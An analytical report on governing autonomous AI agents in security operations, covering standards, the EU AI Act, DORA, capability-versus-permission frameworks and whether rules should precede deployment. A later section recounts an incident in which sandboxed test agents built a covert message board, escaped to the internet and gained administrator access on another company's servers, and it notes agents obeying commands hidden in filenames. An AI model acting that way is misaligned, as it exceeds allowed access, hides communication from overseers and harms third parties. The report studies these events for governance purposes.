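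The performance measures are also easy to misread. Precision is the share of the agent's isolations that are right, and recall is the share of real attacks that it isolates. On the earlier figures, the company's agent would have a recall of 95% but a precision of just under 50%, which an executive could mistake for a failure. The override rate is even harder to interpret. If half of 200 requests are wrong, an analyst who refuses the 100 wrong ones has an override rate of 50%, and so does an analyst who refuses 100 at random.

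Putting containment in the lowest of the three classes seems wrong for an agent that acts alone. Megas and colleagues point out that "foundational" does not mean unimportant, and that organisations can set their own priorities. The company should treat containment as a 1.

NIST released its draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and took public comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarizes themes for that draft, including governance problems and requests for more specific, risk-based guidance. In its takeaways from a workshop on the profile, NIST reported that participants regarded keeping a human in the loop as the current standard for AI accountability. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. The project page, now called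 NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no later draft.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so searches for new federal guidance on AI should include both terms.

### NIST's unfinished overlays and the new incident practices

NIST is also working on control overlays for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of security controls tailored from a general baseline. The baseline here comes from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use that catalogue, so an overlay could eventually have more practical force than the profile, at least inside government.

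NIST's overlays for AI agents are still at an early stage. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and multi-agent systems, but offers no draft for either. The only published outline, which NIST (2026) prepared in January, is for predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts. A company that wants detailed federal controls for a SOC agent therefore has to adapt the general catalogue on its own.

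The most recent US document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for when an agent gets out of control. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The practices include retaining evidence, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The last supports the company's decision to set conditions for a restart.

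The practices cover fewer SOC failures than their title suggests. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent that bypasses the gateway and isolates a server would qualify. An agent that wrongly isolates a workstation within its limits probably would not, because it has broken no rule. An agent that obeys a command hidden in a filename would not qualify either, because the definition excludes actions directed by an attacker. These last two failures are more likely in a SOC than the first, so the company's incident procedure has to cover all three.

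### ISO/IEC 42001 and the SANS guidelines

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or tender requires it, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

The standard requires AI risk and impact assessments, criteria for acceptable risk, internal audits and management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as roles, event logs, suppliers and intended use. A company decides which controls it needs and justifies any it leaves out.

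A certificate is good evidence that somebody has asked the questions in the company's standard, but it reveals little about the answers. Two certified companies could have opposite rules on automatic isolation, and either could run an agent with a high error rate as long as management had assessed and accepted the risk.

The SANS Institute's *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, released in draft in 2025, are more technical. They cover access controls, data protection, deployment, the security of a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring, and governance. These voluntary guidelines focus mostly on protecting AI systems from attackers. They are more useful for building the gateway than for deciding how much authority the agent should have.

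### Is a SOC agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, became law in August 2024 and binds companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Most of these requirements fall on providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and the rest fall on deployers, which use the system. If the invented company had European offices, it would normally be a deployer.

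One of the two main ways a SOC agent could become high-risk is through its use in critical infrastructure. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. An agent that only investigates and contains attacks therefore seems to fall outside this category, even at a water company. If it also balanced the load on the pumps, its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity.

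The exclusion is uncertain because it appears in a recital, which guides interpretation but cannot override an article. Article 3 defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An agent that could wrongly disconnect the computers controlling a water plant might meet that definition. The exclusion probably holds for an ordinary security product, but a utility should not rely on it to justify letting an agent isolate control systems on its own.

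The other route is through employment. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, to allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or traits, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Recital 55 doesn't help here, since it concerns only safety components. The classification depends on what the system is for:

| Use of AI in a SOC | Likely to be high-risk? | Reason |
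|---|---|---|
| Isolating a workstation after a malware alert | No | It judges activity on a machine, not the worker |
| Scoring employees as possible insider threats | Probably | It monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour |
| Rating analysts on how they handle planted test requests | Yes | It evaluates their performance |
| Giving alerts to whichever analyst has been quickest | Yes | It allocates tasks on the basis of individual behaviour |

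A vendor could argue that insider-threat scoring protects the network and does not evaluate employees, but that argument is weaker if managers use the scores in disciplinary cases. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people. A system that predicts whether an employee is trustworthy almost certainly profiles people.

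A company can also change a system's classification by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. If a manager at the invented company used the isolation agent to rank accounts clerks by how carelessly they opened attachments, the company could legally become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it bought the agent as a security tool. The action boundary should therefore require legal review before anyone uses the agent or its findings to evaluate staff.

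### What high-risk status would add

For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The company's retention periods of one and three years exceed this minimum. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and inform workers before using such a system in the workplace.

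Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, so an agent that acts alone could comply. It also sets no time limit for intervening, although a SOC would have trouble showing effective oversight if the only analyst who could stop the system was asleep.

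Under the original text of the EU AI Act, the duties for Annex III uses applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Because the original date has passed, a company with a borderline system should confirm the current date in the consolidated text before relying on the delay. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

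The company's isolation agent is probably not high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply to it. The Act places much stricter requirements on an AI that rates analysts than on one that can cut off the payment server. Article 4, however, applied from February 2025 regardless of risk category. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, though the Commission's proposal would soften that duty too.

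### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act became binding on 22 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear power, hiring and loan decisions. Businesses that develop such AI or offer it in their products must have a risk management plan, arrange human supervision, protect users, explain results as far as technically feasible, and keep records of these measures.

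The Act's list of high-impact areas does not include cybersecurity as a separate area. An agent that protects office computers at an ordinary company is therefore unlikely to be high-impact. One at a power company is harder to classify because the Act has no equivalent of the EU's recital on cybersecurity components. A business can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

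The Act also distinguishes businesses that provide AI from those that only use it. The invented company would probably be a user, with few duties, while a managed service provider that sold AI monitoring to Korean customers would be a provider. Administrative fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. A fine would cost a company far less than wrongly isolating a payment server once.

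### A financial regime that expects automatic isolation

The law closest to the company's plan is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies, and it governs their computer systems whether or not those systems use AI.

Article 9 requires these firms to manage their networks soundly, which may include using automated mechanisms to isolate affected systems during an attack. It also requires them to design their network connections so that staff can instantly sever or segment them. Too little automation can therefore be a compliance problem, as can too much. For example, a bank that required lengthy approval for every isolation might have difficulty showing that it could contain an attack in time.

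DORA also makes several parts of a governance standard mandatory. The management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the firm must set a risk tolerance that fits its risk appetite. The firm must record its incidents, set recovery time objectives and test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year. It remains fully responsible for work it outsources, so a bank cannot pass its duties to the vendor of an agent.

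An agent's own mistake could be a reportable incident. If a bank's agent wrongly isolated a payment server, the outage might affect enough customers for long enough to count as major. The bank would then have to send its regulator a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident that way, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The audit record therefore has to be usable within hours.

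DORA requires a firm to be able to isolate systems quickly but lets the firm choose who or what gives the order. It does not specify which machines an agent may isolate or when a person must approve.

### What the instruments cover

In the table, "required" means the law creates a duty for the organisations or systems in the first column, "advised" means a voluntary document recommends something on the subject, and a dash means the instrument has no specific rule. The table omits the incident practices, the SANS guidelines and NIST's unfinished overlays, which cover only some of its subjects.

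| Instrument | Appetite | Boundaries | Accountability | Approval | Stopping | Records | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| Australian July statement | – | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| NIST profile (draft) | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised | Advised |
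| ISO/IEC 42001 | Advised | Advised | Advised | – | – | Advised | Advised |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Required | Required | Oversight only | Required | Required | Required |
| Korean act, high-impact AI | Required | – | Required | Supervision only | – | Required | – |
| DORA, financial firms | Required | Required | Required | – | Recovery only | Required | Required |

The table overstates the coverage, because a single sentence is enough to earn a mark. The two AI laws and DORA barely apply to the company's agent, which is neither high-risk nor high-impact and doesn't work for a financial firm. General laws on privacy, employment and negligence still apply, and sector rules on cybersecurity may too, but nearly everything specific to the agent's authority is advice. Approval is the weakest column even for organisations the three laws cover, since none of them has a general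 rule that a person must approve a containment action before the agent takes it.

Kang and colleagues justify SecODD partly by claiming that existing instruments do not settle whether an agent may act at the moment of execution. The isolation of workstation 2207 is a fair test of whether those instruments answer the four questions SecODD is meant to settle.

The claim is too strong on whether the isolation was authorised. The six-agency guidance recommends checking the agent's identity and authority afresh for each request, at a central point, as the company's gateway does. Like SecODD, the guidance leaves the organisation to list the permitted machines and times.

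The claim is best supported on whether a qualified person could have intervened in time. The EU AI Act requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, and the guidance recommends live monitoring and interruption. Neither sets a response time nor requires the organisation to measure one, although SecODD does require a measurement.

None of these instruments requires that staff be able to undo the isolation before it does much damage. DORA comes closest, because it makes financial firms set recovery times for their functions, but those times apply to a whole service, such as payments, rather than to each type of action an agent can take. The other instruments mention reversal or recovery but set no deadline.

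Existing instruments deal reasonably well with whether an investigator could reconstruct what happened. The guidance, the NIST draft and the EU AI Act all cover logs, and the guidance also covers the agent's reasoning. SecODD mainly adds a score for how complete the evidence is.

The claim is therefore about half right. A company can assemble rules for authorisation and records from existing documents, but it will find little on how quickly a person must be able to intervene or staff must be able to undo a particular action. It has to set those two limits itself, and for most SOC agents no regulator will check whether it has.

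## Whether governance should come before capability

De La Cruz and colleagues argue that managers should bring AI assistance under governance before scaling it up as automation. They do not claim to have shown that companies which follow this order do better. The invented company could do the reverse, switching the agent on now and writing its standard later, since no regulator will check most of its limits.

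### Three readings of "governance first"

"Governance before capability" could mean that a company without rules should not buy an AI agent, should not use one in production, or should not let one act without approval. These restrictions would cause very different delays. Suppose the company needs 60 working days to write its full standard, and any agent must spend 20 working days in shadow mode before it acts on a machine. A company that ignored governance would let the agent isolate workstations without approval from day 20.

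The table compares each reading with that company. It uses the earlier estimates that the agent saves $18,400 a working day compared with leaving every alert to analysts, and that requiring approval reduces that saving by $1,100.

| Until the rules exist, no... | What the company does meanwhile | Agent acts alone from | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Leaves every alert to analysts, then buys and tests the agent | Day 80 | $1.1 million |
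| Production use | Runs shadow mode while it writes the rules | Day 60 | $736,000 |
| Autonomous action | Runs shadow mode, then has a person approve each isolation | Day 60 | $44,000 |

These costs leave out the harm that the rules prevent. Without caps, one faulty detection rule could isolate 3,000 workstations and cost at least $1.2 million. If that were the only danger, banning production use for those 40 days would pay off only if the fault had more than a 61% chance of occurring in that time. The threshold for banning autonomous action would be about 4%, provided that the approver noticed the fault.

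The third reading is therefore by far the easiest to defend. But it leaves a gap, because an agent that waits for approval already has a working route to the isolation tool. The company also needs some rules about the agent's account and gateway before day 20.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

All three readings assume that a company can own a capable agent without giving it much power. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) build a framework on that distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. They rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5, and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5.

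| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Does one bounded task each time a person asks |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes a task that a person has defined | Carries out workflows under supervision; each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other mitigation |
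| 4 | Works out and completes an open-ended workflow from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves individual steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts over long periods | Decides and acts alone within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers assess capability first, because it sets the highest permission level worth considering. A C4 system can have A4 permission at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given how much harm a mistake could do, whether people could reverse it and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. If even A1 is too risky, the organisation should redesign the system instead of deploying it.

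When asked to "find and fix data gaps" in drilling sensor data, one of ExxonMobil's own agents locates the gap, works out the cause from job logs and starts a job to reload the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but hold it at A3, because an unsupervised reload can corrupt other data or waste a lot of computing. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company holds it at A2, where it only advises, because nobody can check its answers against known correct ones and engineers cannot take back a wrongly sized piece of equipment once it is down the well.

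The same two considerations distinguish a SOC agent's powers from one another. Isolating a workstation is like reloading data, since staff can reverse it and soon learn whether it was right. Closing an alert is more like advising on the well, because the SOC may never learn that the decision was wrong.

The framework fits security work badly in two places. Its A3 level does not distinguish isolating a workstation without approval from isolating a server with a person's approval, and that distinction matters most in the company's standard. Its ceiling also seems wrong for playbooks. A playbook cannot reason, so it would rate C1 and could have no more than A1, where a person starts every task. Yet playbooks are simple enough to predict, so SOCs let them isolate machines unattended. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, but their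 table of ceilings does not allow for it.

They also report no error rates or incidents from before and after the limits, so their two cases show that a large company can restrict agents to less than they are capable of doing, but not that this reduced accidents.

### The case for rules first

Authority is hard to take back once people's work depends on it. The invented company can withdraw its agent's power to isolate machines by changing one setting. But suppose the agent works well for a year and the company doesn't replace two analysts who leave. Halting the agent would then create about 14 hours of extra work a day, with nobody to do it. Every analyst would still have the right to stop the agent, but they would all know that the queue would back up if they did. This is a good argument for deciding early how many analysts the company will keep. It is a weaker argument for finishing the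 whole standard before the agent starts, because the dependence takes months to build up.

The agent's speed is a more immediate reason to settle a few governance questions first. A faulty rule could isolate thousands of machines within minutes, so the company has to decide who may stop the agent, and whether a cap should apply, before the agent first acts alone.

Records also have to start early. If the company starts keeping copies of the agent's search results only after the first bad isolation, it will never know what information the agent had that day. The company also needs measurements from before it deploys the agent. A SOC that never recorded how long its analysts took, or how often they isolated the wrong machine, has nothing to compare the agent with and will end up relying on the vendor's estimate of the improvement.

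Finally, rules about authority can outlast the model they were written for. Zheng and colleagues avoid tying their levels to particular models or benchmarks because such levels would soon be out of date. A rule that a person must approve isolating a payment server makes sense whichever model sends the request. But the company's 10% minimum probability depends on how well one model's estimates match reality, so a new model may need a different figure.

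The pace of progress strengthens this argument. In November 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. METR's tasks are largely software work, so the rate for SOC work could be quite different. But a company that waits for the technology to settle before writing any rules will probably wait a very long time, and one that bases its rules on what agents can't yet do may have to rewrite them before they are finished.

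### The case against waiting

Attackers have no approval process. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker has to find an exploit that works, while a defender has to persuade other people to accept an outage. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's warning that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A long period of rule-writing would widen that difference.

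When Chismon wrote this in September 2026, nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the growth in AI's abilities. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The argument from urgency is therefore stronger than it was in the summer, but it partly supports installing patches and fixing passwords, which a company can do without giving an AI any authority.

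The best evidence of what attackers may soon be able to do comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats this kind of progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

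The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. The results are strong evidence that a company can't plan its defences around last year's attackers. But nobody was defending the test network, so the results are very weak evidence for giving a defensive agent authority before there are rules for it. They are also a reason for caution, because a SOC that builds its agent on such a model gives working credentials on its own network to a system that can break into a hardened one.

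Delay would cost $736,000 even if attackers didn't improve (see the first table), assuming nothing replaced the agent in the meantime. If the company ran its crude playbook instead, the agent would add only $2,600 a day, and waiting 40 days would cost $104,000. But the playbook's wrong isolations would exceed the board's quarterly limit well before the 40 days were up.

A subtler objection is that people who have never run the system are likely to write bad rules for it. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. The company's 60-day standard would contain many early guesses, such as how long it takes to reconnect a machine.

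Both sides can use Collingridge's dilemma, because its second half is the same as the argument about dependence. Shadow mode and small trials partly avoid this dilemma by providing experience before the agent has any power. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has taken this approach, testing frontier models in government cyber defence to learn how to apply them safely.

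The remaining objection is that organisations may settle for written rules instead of rules that work in practice. In the SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey, Bromiley reports that 50% of senior security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, against 36% of practitioners. Only 57 leaders took part, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 percentage points. One respondent said the job was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore." Although 69% of organisations ran AI-specific assessments of vendors, 47% of the same group trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit.

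Similarly, ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, but only 12% had a documented and regularly tested way to halt an AI system. It argues that a control's value depends on whether people can carry it out under time pressure. A strict policy can even reduce control. Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute warns in the survey report that telling staff not to use AI leads them to hide their use, which makes it harder to manage.

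This objection is correct about rules that exist only on paper, but it isn't a reason to switch the agent on first. A company that can't enforce ten rules before launch is unlikely to start enforcing them once the agent is in heavy use.

### What went wrong at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is often cited as a reason to put governance before capability. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. But they could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages, and they used it first as a message board and then to get online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates an alert to June.

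| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it then rebuilds Artifactory and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
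| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the message board existed. The breach came about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert, so the agents' speed was not the main problem until the last two days. People had time to act, but no clear rule required them to pass on what they had seen or to stop the test when in doubt.

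OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could still withdraw authority, but doing so late was expensive. It paused some of its training, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold.

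OpenAI did have rules, however. It had an incident response plan, a sandbox it had tested, and software that monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but the monitoring did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor.

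A later experiment better supports Zheng and colleagues' distinction. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The controls around a model can therefore matter a great deal even when its capability stays the same.

The incident is fairly strong evidence that a company needs enforced rules about escalation and stopping before it runs capable agents. It is much weaker evidence about whether to adopt rules before agents, because OpenAI had adopted many of its rules first but had not applied them where it needed them. The agents were also running under reduced safeguards, and their task was to attack software, so the incident doesn't show how often a SOC's agent would behave like this.

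### What the defenders at Hugging Face did

The Hugging Face intrusion also supports using AI early. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI triage connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. A company that had refused to buy any AI until its rules were complete would have had neither the triage nor the agents.

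All the AI work that Hugging Face describes was detection and analysis, which doesn't require the authority to isolate a machine or disable an account. Its experience is therefore good evidence against the first reading of "governance first", but little evidence for or against the third.

The defenders also had a problem that few rule-writers would have foreseen. They first sent the attack logs to commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A standard that permitted only a short list of approved commercial models would have prohibited this switch during the attack. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model beforehand.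 This is governance in advance, but the company learned from the attack that it was needed.

### Surveys and the missing comparison

Most organisations have already put capability first. Between the 2025 and 2026 SANS surveys, the share using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78%, while the share with a formal AI risk programme went from 35% to 36%. In 2026, 41% used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy. Another 13% wanted to use it but were not yet using it.

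Over the same year, the share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. The survey cannot show whether missing policies caused the rise, because it does not report shortcomings separately for teams with and without a policy, and teams that use a tool more will also see more of its faults. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, many of which sell security products, and every respondent's organisation either used AI or planned to. The survey is good evidence that organisations have adopted AI faster than they have governed it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether organisations that put governance first did better.

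Most respondents probably couldn't answer that question about their own organisation. Only 25% tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. The most common measure, used by 45%, was time and money saved, but an agent could do well on that measure by closing every alert without reading it.

None of these surveys and incident accounts compares outcomes at organisations that governed first with outcomes at those that did not. Such a study would have to be large. If 10% of organisations without rules suffered a serious AI-caused outage each year, and rules halved this to 5%, researchers would need about 430 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fair comparison would also be hard to find. Companies that write rules first tend to have more money and better staff, which would make the rules look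 more effective than they are. They may also record more of their incidents, which would make the rules look less effective.

A managed service provider with hundreds of customers could test whether governance should come before capability. It could offer every customer the same agent and basic safeguards, then randomly choose which ones start using it immediately and which wait until a full governance standard is in place. Counting both mistaken isolations and missed attacks in each group would show the harm that waiting causes and prevents.

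### A small minimum, then authority that grows

Until somebody runs that trial, the most defensible position is a compromise in which the company adopts a few binding rules before the agent gets any access, then widens the agent's authority as evidence comes in. Official advice on gradual adoption is consistent with this approach. Cochran suggests that organisations start by naming an owner, listing their AI tools, writing a one-page policy and briefing the team, then reassess after 90 days. He thinks a small company that follows these steps is better off than a large one claiming a maturity it can't prove.

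A rule belongs in the minimum if the company could not make up for its absence later. The company cannot recover logs it never kept, and a cap adopted after 3,000 isolations comes too late to prevent them. But the company can wait to choose the best interval between renewals until it has seen how quickly the agent's performance changes.

| Before the agent can... | The company needs |
|---|---|
| Read live logs | A named owner, a read-only account and a record of every search |
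| Act with approval | A gateway, a qualified approver on call and a stop that staff have tested |
| Act alone | Caps, a rehearsed rollback and results from shadow mode |

The company could prepare the second row during the 20 days of shadow mode, so the rules would not delay the agent. If the company finished the third row by day 30, the agent would need approval for ten working days longer than at a company with no rules, which would cost about $11,000.

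One danger is that the minimum becomes permanent, because finishing the standard may never seem urgent once the agent is saving money. Tying each increase in authority to the next set of rules helps, because managers who want a more powerful agent then have a reason to write them. Zheng and colleagues' separation also makes it easier to reduce an agent's authority, since an organisation can move it from A3 to A2 when conditions change without reassessing its capability.

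Ransomware may also strike before the company has any rules, and leaving the vendor's automatic isolation off could then be the worst choice. The CISO could reasonably turn it on for ordinary workstations, with a cap on isolations and a written authorisation that expires after three days. The authorisation takes minutes to write and still records who decided, which machines are affected and when the authority ends.

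The compromise's hardest problem is that models may change faster than evidence about them accumulates. An action with a 1% error limit needs 299 cases without an error. If the agent requested the action twice a working day, that would take about seven months, and at METR's rate the length of task that models can handle would nearly quadruple in that time. The vendor would probably have replaced the model at least once by then, and the company would have to test the new one. At a company of this size, the agent might therefore always need approval for actions where mistakes would do serious harm. Twenty similar companies could collect 299 cases in eight working days if they pooled their records, although each would still have to check that the results held on its own network.
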